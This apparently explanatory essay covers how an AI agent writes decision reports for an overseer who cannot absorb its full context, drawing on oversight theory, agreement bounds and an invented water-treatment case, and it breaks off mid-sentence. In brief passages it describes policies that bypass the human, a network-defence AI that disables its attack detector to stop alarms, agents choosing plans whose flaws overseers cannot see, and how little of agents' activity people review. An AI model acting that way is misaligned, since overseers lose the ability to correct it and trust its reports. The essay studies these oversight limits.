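# Explaining a decision to an overseer who cannot absorb the full context

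## What an AI agent does when it asks a person to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. A coding agent edits files, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again; other agents book travel, move money or run equipment. The companies that deploy agents usually require them to ask a person before taking certain actions, such as deleting a database or restarting a server. The agent stops, sends that person a message and waits. The person whose decision the agent asks for and follows is called the overseer. An agent defers when it lets the overseer decide instead of acting on its own judgment. Its message, called a decision report, tells the overseer what there is to decide and why it matters.

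In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 pause during a task to ask a person to approve individual operations. They think the person is indispensable for now because the agent cannot see everything that determines whether an action is acceptable, such as what the user meant and how much risk the user will accept.

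But the agent also knows things the overseer doesn't. By the time a question comes up, the agent may have worked for hours and read thousands of pages, while the overseer has only a message and a few minutes. Even an honest message leaves out nearly everything the agent has seen, and one of the omitted facts might have changed the overseer's answer.

### When the agent hands over a decision

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe mathematically an agent that defers to an overseer, which they call the mentor. The mentor may be a human or a program already known to be safe.

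The agent keeps a list of world-models, which are candidate descriptions of how its surroundings respond to what it does. It gives each one a probability and updates the probabilities after every observation. To make a plan, it ranks the world-models and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fixed share, β, of its total belief. Suppose there are three, with probabilities of 70%, 22% and 8%. With β at 0.9 the agent takes the first two, which cover 92%, and ignores the third. With β at 0.95 it has to take all three. It then looks for the plan whose worst result across those models is the least bad:

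best plan = the plan *p* with the highest value of min V(*p*, *w*, *h*), where the minimum runs over the world-models *w* that the agent took

Here V(*p*, *w*, *h*) is the agent's expected reward from following plan *p* in world *w* after history *h*, with later rewards counting for less. The history lists every action, observation and reward so far, in order. Raising β makes the agent more pessimistic, because an unlikely world where a plan earns little reward can then rule out that plan.

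A pessimistic agent of this kind tends to avoid anything new, so it would learn little without the mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when the agent's worst-case value is zero, which means that every plan the agent has might yield no reward.

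Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The second result follows roughly from the first, because the agent asks when the mentor might do much better, and that possibility disappears as the agent learns.

They also prove that, for any event that has never happened and that a program could detect within set limits of time and memory, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if β is close enough to 1. One of the agent's world-models matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. With β that high, this model will probably stay among those the agent plans for. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks. Nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. The approach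 has serious limitations. For a rich set of world-models, no computer could carry out the calculation. The true world also has to be among the agent's models, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there.

### A mentor who has the history and an overseer who has a message

The proofs also rest on an assumption that is easy to miss in the notation. Cohen and Hutter write the mentor's policy as a function of the whole history. When their agent defers, the mentor already has everything the agent has seen, so nobody has to explain anything. An overseer in practice sees a message about the history. If *h* is the history, *m* the message and *a* the action, the two cases look like this:

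| | Cohen and Hutter's mentor | An overseer in practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | *h* | *m* = report(*h*) |
| What the person chooses | *a* = mentor(*h*) | *a* = overseer(*m*) = overseer(report(*h*)) |

(The mentor may also choose at random, with odds that depend on *h*. The contrast is the same.)

The problem arises when the agent turns the history *h* into a report *m*. If two histories call for opposite answers but the agent writes the same report for both, the overseer will give the same answer to both and be wrong about one of them, however good their judgment is.

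The theorems still hold, but they guarantee less. An overseer who answers from reports still has a policy that depends on the history, through the report. The overseer and the report together can therefore replace the mentor in the formulas, as long as the rule for writing reports stays fixed and the agent's list of possible mentors includes this combination. The agent is then at least as good as *a person answering from reports*, which is a weak guarantee if the reports are poor. The safety result is weakened more, because it covers disasters the agent would cause by itself but not those the mentor might choose. Someone who would never cause a disaster after seeing the full history might well approve one from a summary.

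Cohen and Hutter raise a related worry about schemes others have proposed, in which a mentor watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong. Such a mentor, they write, "may not recognize action sequences which lead to critical failure", even if those sequences are too complicated for the mentor ever to stumble on alone. Their own agent avoids the problem by having the mentor pick the action. The problem returns when an agent asks for approval, because the overseer has to judge a plan made by a much better-informed party.

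Later models mostly keep the assumption that the human sees what the agent sees. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even where some mistakes are permanent. The mentor demonstrates the right move for the current state, and the paper lists total observability among its "standard yet limiting" assumptions. In Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Both see the same state and choose at the same time. The human can replace the agent's proposed action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees; otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

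In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a human and an AI assistant want exactly the same thing, but each sees only part of the situation. In one example, the human wants some files deleted and knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Running nothing is worth 0.

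If the assistant always asks and can add nothing to the question, the human does best by approving only on version 2.0, which gives an average of +1. The pair do better, averaging +1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best available policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though neither wants to mislead the other. If the assistant can send one word, "legacy" or "modern", the human can decide knowing both the version and the type of code, and the average rises to +2.

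Garber and colleagues show that if an assistant can send the human its entire observation, always deferring to the human is among the best policies. If the assistant can send only a limited set of messages, always deferring may not be among the best policies. Oddly, in some games, allowing one more possible message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. Their model also assumes that the human is perfectly rational and takes in any message without effort, which is not true of any real overseer.

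### What real requests contain

A request for approval in a working system is short. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format, the Agent-to-Human protocol. (Twilio's *Introducing A2H* describes a separate protocol with the same name.) Under Liang and colleagues' protocol, an agent contacts a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, when the action would have irreversible effects, or when it is stuck in a loop or has run out of permitted steps. It sends a packet containing the *reason* it is asking, the *context* of what has happened, and the *required input* from the person. The agent can ask for permission, a choice between options or a missing piece of information, or it can send a message that only notifies. The person sees a one-line summary, a longer body of text and buttons such as approve, reject and modify.

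The case study simulates an agent repairing an online checkout service. The agent cannot determine which of two configuration files is live, so it sends a senior engineer called Bob a card with two buttons. Later it asks to restart the production cluster, using another card that shows the changed lines and a red approval button. Bob reviews the changes and approves. Both questions are easy for Bob because he already knows the system, and the other information he needs fits on a card.

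Other designs are similar. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, the request includes the name of the tool the agent would use, the proposed inputs and a rationale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a color showing how hard the action is to undo, and an expandable panel with the agent's reasons, so an overseer in a hurry can approve without opening the panel. These formats specify the fields in a request, but somebody still has to decide which few sentences, out of all the information the agent has, go in the context field.

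### An invented case: changing a city's disinfectant

The following invented case recurs at each stage of the problem. An AI agent runs a city's water treatment and proposes switching the disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. The switch would cut harmful by-products of disinfection by 40%, but it has a 10% chance of releasing lead from the city's old pipes, which would do far more harm than the by-products. A 90-day test on sample pipes would show whether the switch would release lead.

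The agent defers to the duty manager, who knows no corrosion chemistry and has ten minutes. The evidence fills 2,000 pages. At a page a minute, the manager could read ten of them and would understand few of those. In Liang and colleagues' terms, the required input is a simple yes or no and the reason is easy to state, since lead in the taps is hard to undo, but the context is all 2,000 pages.

Something close to this happened in Washington, D.C. in November 2000, when the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the city's water, replaced free chlorine with chloramine. By-products fell by an estimated 47% on average, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency notice *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*. But high chlorine levels had formed a scale of lead inside the lead pipes that did not dissolve in water, and under chloramine it began to dissolve, as DC Water's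 *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* explains.

From June 2002 to December 2004, more than a tenth of the sampled households had lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which a utility must act. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) cites records of more than 4,000 homes over that level, and of a few homes and a school above 5,000 parts per billion. The aqueduct could not easily go back to free chlorine. Its general manager told The Washington Times (2004) that doing so would break federal rules, and the EPA warned that it might raise cancer risks across the whole service area.

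The pipe test has a real counterpart too. *Keeping lead out of drinking water when switching disinfectants*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a test in which a team at the university ran chlorinated water through lead pipes for 66 weeks to grow the scale, then switched to chloramine. Lead rose from 5 to more than 100 micrograms per liter within five days in the untreated pipes, but stayed below 10 in pipes first treated for 14 weeks with orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor. Ninety days would therefore be ample for a test like the one in the invented case, provided the sample pipes already carried the scale.

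In Washington, the general manager said of the effect on lead, "We didn't know it at the time." The invented city differs in an important way, because its agent has both the 10% chance and the 90-day test somewhere in its file. It is still unclear whether the city's manager will receive them in a usable form.

The last assumption is that the agent is honest. It writes nothing it believes to be false, and it wants the manager to choose as the manager would after absorbing the whole file. Real institutions do not always meet this standard. Renner quotes a 2004 inquiry which found that managers at Washington's water utility had decided to "downplay" some of the lead results in public. Assuming honesty sets aside the problem of detecting deception and leaves the problem of conveying 2,000 pages' worth of reasons to a person with ten minutes.

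## How much can be cut from a report before the decision changes

Turning a 2,000-page file into a short message is a form of compression. A compressed music file leaves out sounds that few listeners would notice. A decision report can leave out any fact that wouldn't change the overseer's choice, so a sensible way to measure what the report has lost is to ask how much worse the choice becomes. As before, *h* is the history and *m* the report:

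loss(*m*) = the highest U(*a*, *h*) over all available actions *a*, minus U(overseer(*m*), *h*)

U(*a*, *h*) is the expected value of action *a* given everything in *h*, by the overseer's own standards. The loss is the value of the best action minus the value of the action the overseer picks after reading. A loss of zero means the overseer chose as well as someone who had absorbed the whole file, even if the overseer understood very little of it.

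### Two sentences in place of 2,000 pages

In the water example, suppose the outcomes have these values, in arbitrary units:

| | Pipes stable (90%) | Lead released (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first | +7 | −3 | +6 |

The test costs 3 in money and delay. If the sample pipes pass, the city switches to chloramine, and if they fail it keeps chlorine. The manager's choice depends on what the report mentions:

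| Report mentions | Manager's choice | Expected value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer by-products only | Approve | −11 | 17 |
| Also the lead risk | Refuse | 0 | 6 |
| Also the lead risk and the test | Test first | +6 | 0 |

The agent can replace the whole file with two sentences, one about the lead risk and one about the test. They don't have to be very precise. Testing is the best choice at any lead risk between 1.5% and 70%, so if half the file is about whether the risk is 8% or 12%, the agent can cut that half without changing the decision.

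The loss measures how good the choice was, which can differ from how things turn out. If the manager approves without hearing about lead, nine times out of ten nothing goes wrong with the pipes, the by-products fall and nobody has a reason to review the decision. An agent that learned to write reports from outcomes alone would usually find that leaving out the risk had worked well.

### When the agent is wrong about values or options

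The two-sentence report works only if the agent knows what the manager cares about and what the manager can do.

Errors about *how much* the manager cares are often harmless. The agent assumed that a lead release is worth −200, but the manager would choose the test at any value below −30. Missing a concern is more serious. Suppose the file also records that chloramine is dangerous to dialysis patients unless their clinic filters it out, and that the city's only clinic has no such filter. The agent treats this as a small equipment cost and leaves it out of the report. The manager, who thinks of the patients, would count any switch made before the clinic is ready as 15 points worse. Testing and then switching is now worth −7.5 on average, so the manager should refuse. The two-sentence report still leads to the test, and unless somebody mentions the clinic during the 90 days, the loss is 7.5.

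The agent can also be wrong about the options. Suppose the agent's file shows that orthophosphate would protect the pipes, as it did in the Washington University test, but the agent leaves this out of its report because the city owns no equipment for adding it. The manager knows that a neighboring utility would lend some. Suppose also that treating the pipes first and then switching is worth +8 whatever state the pipes are in. A manager who isn't told about the treatment tests instead and loses 2 points. The agent calculates the loss as zero because it considered only three actions, and treatment wasn't one of them. When the overseer knows things the agent doesn't, the formula should be corrected so that the comparison is with the best action given their combined knowledge.

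### What a fact is worth

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected value of deciding with the information minus the expected value of deciding without it. Suppose the manager could find out for free whether the pipes would release lead. The manager would approve in the nine good cases and refuse in the bad one, for an average of +9. Without that knowledge, the best choice is to refuse, for 0. The knowledge is therefore worth 9, and a test that provides it but costs 3 has a net value of 6.

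The same arithmetic applies to sentences in a report, except that the value of one sentence can depend on another. Adding only the sentence about lead moves the manager from approving to refusing, which is worth 11. Adding only the sentence about the test is worth nothing, because a manager who doesn't know of any danger sees no reason for a test that costs 3, though a suspicious manager might ask what it was for. Adding both sentences is worth 17. An agent that scored each fact separately and cut those that scored zero would cut the sentence about the test, and the manager would refuse a plan worth testing.

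Value of information always refers to a particular decision. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for *every* decision. Report A is at least as informative as report B if someone holding only A could produce B from it by shortening it, rounding it or adding random errors. Statisticians call this garbling. In symbols, there has to be a fixed rule G, which doesn't look at *h*, such that

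P(B = *b* given *h*) = the sum over *a* of G(*b* given *a*) × P(A = *a* given *h*)

Blackwell proved that report B can be reconstructed from report A exactly when a rational person would do at least as well with A as with B, whatever their values, options and prior beliefs. Many pairs of reports can't be ranked this way. For example, nobody could reconstruct a summary of the lead results from a summary of the by-product results, or the reverse, so each is better for some decisions.

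The theorem also means that if a cut removes something the reader can't reconstruct, the shorter report is worse for some possible decision. Suppose a report shows only a green light for any lead risk below 1.5%. The light is as useful as the exact figure to the manager in the example, who should approve rather than test whenever the risk is below 1.5%. But a manager who values a lead release at −1,000 should approve only below 0.3%. With only the green light, this manager can't distinguish a risk of 0.1%, where they should approve, from a risk of 1%, where they should test.

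An exact figure is safer. "10%" is as useful as the whole file if the reader's choice depends only on whether lead is released and the reader accepts how the agent got the figure. It doesn't help with the dialysis clinic. Both conditions matter because an agent can shorten a file this much only by assuming something about the reader's decision.

### When extra information makes decisions worse

Blackwell's readers can't be harmed by extra information, because they can always ignore it. People sometimes can be. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, studied when to give people help with a classification task. The person sees some basic material about a case *x*, and a policy decides whether to show them a further piece of information, such as a machine-learning model's prediction. They define the value of showing it as

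VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is the average person's expected error without the extra information and *r*₁ is the expected error with it. The value is negative if the information makes people's decisions worse. Suppose the policy may show the information in only 30% of cases. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is a threshold rule: show it in the 30% of cases where its value is highest, but never where the value is negative, even if that leaves some of the allowance unused.

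Nobody can observe this value directly, because the same person can't judge the same case afresh both with and without help. It was estimated instead from different people who had judged the same cases in each condition. In one dataset, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. They were right about 79% of the time on their own and about 76% when they always saw the model's label. With a learned policy that had a 30% allowance, they were right about 81% of the time. In another dataset, people identified objects in noisy images, and a short list of likely answers raised their accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The learned policy reached 86% by showing the list in most cases.

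On the emails, offering help based on the model's uncertainty never did better than giving no help, because the help wasn't useful in some of the hard cases.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 participants, comparing help that the policy chose with help that people asked for. The policy's choices led to higher accuracy on the images (80% against 77%), but there was no reliable difference on the emails. This may be because participants followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had requested it, but only 85% when they had not.

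This is fairly narrow evidence about decision reports. The extra information was a machine's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, so the email result doesn't show that *true facts* make people choose worse. The policy also shows or withholds all the information at once, whereas an agent writing a report has to choose among thousands of facts. And the policy learns from many past decisions of the same kind, while a city changes its disinfectant perhaps once in a generation. Still, the result counts against the advice that an agent in doubt should include more.

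### How much a person can read

Even if extra pages did no harm, reading speed would limit how much the duty manager could read. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, Marc Brysbaert put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. In ten minutes the duty manager can read about 2,400 words, or ten short pages or about five dense technical ones. Reading 2,000 short pages would take about 33 hours. A city could pay someone to do that in a week, but the reader would still have to understand the chemistry.

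At the companies that build the most capable agents, people read only a tiny fraction of the record. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week from agents working inside Anthropic as possibly harmful, and that people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the share of transcripts flagged that people review about 0.0001% of the agents' activity, or less.

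In an extreme case from mathematics, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. The effort took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb, that is nearly 100 billion words. One person reading day and night would need about 780 years to read them, and keeping up with the agents would have taken around 78,000 people reading without a break. Much of the text was presumably mathematics and code, which people read more slowly than prose.

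Yet an overseer needs almost none of this text to determine whether the theorem is true, because the system also produced a version of the proof that a computer can check. The proof cannot replace the record for other questions, such as whether any of the 10,000 agents did something it shouldn't have.

### Agreeing on a number without sharing the file

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to summarize the file. It could state its estimate of the risk, the manager could reply with their own, and they could go back and forth until the numbers matched. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two honest people who reason by the rules of probability and start from the same *prior* (the same probabilities before either sees any evidence) can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal.

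Aumann's theorem leaves open how long Alice and Bob would have to talk, but *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that the conversation is short. Alice announces her estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1, Bob updates on it and announces his own, and they continue taking turns. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 1/4 with a probability of 3/4, they need at most 64 messages. The limit doesn't depend on how much Alice and Bob know, so it is the same whether the file has one page or 2,000.

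The proof tracks the average of the square of each person's estimate over everything that might be true. This average rises as a person becomes better informed, because their estimates move toward 0 or 1. While the two are still likely to disagree by more than ε, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so this can continue for only a limited number of messages. Each message can be just two bits, enough to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving a number, although the limit on messages in Aaronson's proof is then about 3,000 times larger.

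These numbers are small compared with everything the file might contain, but large for a manager with ten minutes. Suppose the agent and the manager want to agree on the value of approving the switch, which can range from −200 to +10. The agent estimates −11, so the manager has to get within 11 points of that estimate, on a 210-point scale, to be sure of seeing that approving is worse than refusing. The formula allows up to about 3,600 messages for a 90% chance of getting that close, though they might well finish sooner.

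Two people can also agree on a number without sharing their reasons for it. If Alice has seen one fair coin land and Bob has seen another, each will put the probability that the coins match at 50%. They could repeat "50%" forever without learning whether the coins match. If each said "heads" or "tails" instead, they would both know. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that it is still an open question under what circumstances an agreed estimate is approximately correct.

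In the water example, the manager and the agent could agree exactly that the risk of lead is 10%, and the manager would still refuse, with a loss of 6, because the manager can't tell from that number that a test exists. They would also have to discuss the value of testing, and someone would have to know to raise it.

### Without a common prior

Aumann and Aaronson both assume a common prior, and Aaronson ends by calling that assumption "fundamentally misguided" as an account of why people disagree. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops it and extends the theory to any number of people and AI agents who have to agree about any number of tasks. For one person, one AI agent and one task, the number of messages that always suffices grows in proportion to

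*D* + 1/(ε²δ²)

where *D* is the number of different states the task could be in. The size of the subject now matters again, and it grows quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts about a water system already give more than a billion states.

That is an upper bound, so fewer messages might be enough. Nayebi also proves a lower bound. For *M* tasks and *N* participants, some problems require on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, however the participants communicate. Nayebi presents this as a fundamental barrier to alignment, and it is one when the number of tasks or participants is enormous. But for a single decision between one agent and one overseer, agreement within 1% takes only about seven bits, ignoring constant factors. The bound is therefore a bigger worry for an overseer who answers thousands of unrelated requests than for the duty manager. In the proof's hard problems, everyone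 also has the same prior, so the bound doesn't show how much more communication different priors would require.

Nayebi's first suggested remedy is to shrink the task. A decision report does this when it reduces a file to three options, although whoever picks the options can also steer the choice. The precision required also varies by task. In a talk about the paper, Nayebi contrasts making a sandwich with running a nuclear power plant, where close agreement matters much more.

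Both theories become less practical once the participants have limited computing power. Aaronson's method for such participants needs more than 2^36,864 basic steps even when ε and δ are both 1/2. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) improves on this with methods that run in polynomial time and need no assumptions about how the evidence is distributed.

Even with faster methods, a harder problem remains, which is that people don't respond to a stated number as Bob does. Bob knows what evidence would have led Alice to each number she might say, so he can infer something about what she has seen from her estimate. A manager who lacks the concepts of corrosion chemistry doesn't know what evidence would have led the agent to write 10% rather than 1%. In Aaronson's example of how far people are from the theory, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice says 90%.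 Under the theory, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but in an ordinary argument she would be lucky to get him to 15%.

If the duty manager did behave like Bob, the agent would gain little by asking about the risk. The manager has almost no evidence of their own about the pipes, so they would adopt the agent's estimate of 10%.

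## When the overseer lacks the concepts the reasons depend on

The duty manager can understand the sentence "chloramine has a 10% chance of releasing lead", but the reasons behind it are harder to follow because they depend on concepts from corrosion chemistry that the manager has never encountered.

On LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, people call this gap *inferential distance*, meaning the number of ideas a listener must learn before an argument makes sense. The distance depends on the listener as well as the subject. According to the forum's glossary entry, *Inferential Distance*, a physicist who had never heard of evolution would find the evidence for it easy to follow.

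In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people expect a claim to be at most one step of explanation away from what their listener already knows, and he traces this expectation to prehistory. Human ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, with no writing, so everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis was or why they should drink the water. If someone made a claim with no obvious support, the others could safely assume that the speaker was lying or stupid.

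The same assumption fails when a scientist talks to someone unfamiliar with science. If a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation, the argument impresses a physicist, who knows how well simple theories have done from Newton to Einstein. To most other people it sounds like a minor point in the theory's favor, so they decide that the biologist is infatuated with an idea, while the biologist decides that they are idiots. Yudkowsky writes that, in the failed explanations he has seen, the explainer usually went back one step toward what the listener knew when two or more were needed. The essay reports no experiments, and its account of prehistory is a guess, though psychologists have since tested how badly speakers misjudge their listeners.

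Small chances of confusion add up over ten steps. If a reader has a 90% chance of following each step, independently of the others, the chance of following all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader with ten minutes has only one minute for each step. Someone who gets lost at the fourth step may not know whether the argument is bad or they are missing an idea, because in either case the next claim doesn't seem to follow.

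### Where the duty manager drops out

In the water example, the agent's reasons form a chain of about ten steps:

1. Some of the city's old houses get their water through lead pipes.
2. Lead in drinking water harms people, especially children.
3. A mineral crust, or scale, grows on the inside of a lead pipe and separates the metal from the water.
4. The amount of lead in the water therefore depends on how easily the scale dissolves.
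5. Lead can form several different minerals, and how strongly the water oxidizes the lead (pulls electrons away from it) determines which one forms.
6. Free chlorine oxidizes strongly. Over the years it turns much of the scale into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves.
7. Chloramine oxidizes too weakly to keep lead dioxide stable.
8. After a switch, the lead dioxide turns into other lead minerals that dissolve much more easily.
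9. The danger in this city depends on how much lead dioxide its pipes carry, and from the evidence in the file the agent estimates a 10% chance of a release.
10. A 90-day test on sample pipes with the same scale would show whether lead comes out.

The manager already knows the first two steps, has seen scale in old pipes, and can accept step 4 after a moment's thought. The manager can't follow step 5, or steps 6 to 8, which depend on it. Steps 9 and 10 are in ordinary language again, so the manager can understand them but has to take the agent's word for them.

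A missing concept can also lead the reader to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the agent writes only, for brevity, that chloramine is a weaker oxidant than chlorine. A corrosion chemist would read this as a warning, but the manager would probably find it reassuring, since a weaker chemical ought to do less damage to old pipes. The manager may also remember that a nearby city switched years ago and had no trouble. That is poor evidence if the other city never used enough chlorine to form lead dioxide, but a manager who doesn't know about lead dioxide has no reason to ask how much chlorine the city used.

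### Facts, concepts and knowledge that may not translate

Some of what the manager lacks is just a fact, such as that the city's dialysis clinic has no filter for chloramine. The agent can supply that fact in one sentence, because the manager already knows what a clinic and a filter are.

An overseer who lacks a concept needs a lesson, with examples and time to try the idea out, or help from somebody who already understands it. More facts don't help if the manager doesn't understand why they matter, so someone who doesn't know why lead dioxide is important won't understand the decision any better after reading forty more measurements of it.

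Part of the agent's knowledge may also match no human concept, so that no lesson could convey it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has written about a broader category, *inaccessible information*. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, another writer's explanation of the idea, defines it roughly as anything a model knows that an outsider can't reliably learn.

Some of this information is inaccessible because people can't tell a true explanation from a convincing one. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true reason is that Bob refuses it every third day, but "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more plausible. If people reward the explanation they prefer because they can't check either one, they may train the model to say whatever convinces them.

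An honest agent would avoid that but could still have trouble translating. In another example from the same source, someone asks an AI why Alice is coughing. The AI has worked out that exotic nanobots are making her ill, but the person has no concept of them. A poor translation is the answer a human would give from the same observations, that Alice is sick. A better one adds that the cause is something the AI can't put into human terms, that ordinary diagnosis will miss it, and that it may be a sign of a technological catastrophe.

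Christiano argues that a lossy translation may be acceptable as long as people can understand the *consequences*. In the water example, the agent might predict the lead release from a pattern in hundreds of sensor readings that corresponds to nothing in chemistry. It could still tell the manager that lead may come out of the taps and that a test would show it, and the manager could choose the test. This wouldn't work if the manager had no concept of the harm itself.

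It is unclear how much of an AI's knowledge depends on concepts its overseer lacks. One commenter objected that the examples can't be genuine, because if people really couldn't fit something into their way of seeing the world, nobody could name it. Nanobots are a poor example, since most people could grasp the idea in a minute or two.

Chess programs offer some evidence. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network's activity. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. It detected human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early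 layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, where random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score 50%. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting toward alien representations. A more mundane possibility is that those layers drop whatever the program no longer needs to pick its move.

### Refusing what you don't understand

Suppose an agent proposes an action that would turn out well, for reasons the overseer can't grasp. If the overseer permits only what they understand, they have to refuse this action and every other good action of this kind. If they permit it anyway, they can no longer use their own understanding to check the agent.

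In the water example, a manager who refuses everything they can't follow will refuse both the switch and the test, and forgo 6 points. But if the agent had made a mistake in the chemistry and reported a lead risk of 1% instead of 10%, a manager who trusted that figure would approve the switch at once. At the true risk, that decision is worth −11 points. Someone who understood step 5 might have caught the mistake.

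A critic in a forum debate about Christiano's proposals asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to anything they didn't understand. This would limit the agent to what the overseer can follow, but AI assistants could raise that limit later by helping the overseer understand more. The reply was that the overseer might never catch up. By the time they could follow today's reasons, a more capable agent would have better actions, with reasons that are harder to understand. Meanwhile, developers with less strict overseers would have more useful agents. The rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences that people understand and many that they don't.

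The overseer could go by results instead. If similar actions have worked before, that is a reason to approve another one, and the person defending the proposals argued that an overseer needs this kind of reasoning. But results can mislead. Suppose someone wants an AI to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. Disabling the attack detector earns the same reward as stopping the attackers. An honest agent wouldn't do this deliberately, but it might disable the detector by accident, see the alarms stop, and recommend more changes like that one.

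The critic also suggested that the agent explain its reasons along with each proposal. That helps if the action is good, but if it is bad, the overseer needs to hear the reasons against it, which the agent may not have thought of. A second agent could argue the other side, but it is still unclear whether people can judge such debates well. Some of the agent's knowledge also comes from complicated patterns across its training data, which a short explanation may not convey.

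Finally, asking "Would I approve of this if I had thought of it myself?" can mislead the overseer, because people who work out a sophisticated plan themselves usually understand why it works. An agent may instead have searched through thousands of plans for the one that looks best to the overseer. Such a search favors plans whose flaws the overseer can't see, even if nobody intends it to.

### Breaking the reasons into small steps

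Christiano's proposals rely heavily on breaking a hard question into pieces that a person can judge with help from AI assistants. The agent could split step 5 into smaller claims: metals combine with oxygen; iron forms red rust where there is plenty of oxygen and black rust where there is little; lead also forms different compounds in different conditions; and chlorine can react with metals as oxygen does. Each claim is easy to judge, and a patient manager could get through the whole chain this way. But the ten steps would become perhaps thirty, leaving the manager twenty seconds for each.

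Small steps don't guarantee understanding either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

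Whether this matters depends on the question the overseer has to answer. Someone who only has to say whether a theorem is true doesn't need the intuition behind it. But a manager who has checked each step of the argument about lead dioxide may still be unable to say whether the danger would be smaller if the city switched for only part of the year.

Checking that each step is correct also can't reveal whether the chain leaves out something important. None of the ten steps about lead mentions the dialysis clinic, so a manager could check them all correctly and never think of the clinic.

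Another participant in the debate doubted that every judgment can be split up. A company's founders may know what kind of person should succeed them without being able to explain it to a recruiter, and passing that knowledge through a team of assistants could badly distort it. The participant thought this didn't matter for narrow tasks such as playing Go or much of engineering, but that in open-ended work an AI without human concepts might make a disastrous mistake in good faith. The reply was that such mistakes are probably rare, and that an AI doesn't need to share human concepts to be safe. Some engineering tasks also require open-ended judgment, such as changing a disinfectant, where someone has to weigh the risk to dialysis patients against the risk from by-products.

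### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can learn at least some of the concepts a machine has found on its own. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several worse ones, and recorded the activity of its network at each move as a long list of numbers, *z*. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the preferred continuation a higher score at every move *t*:

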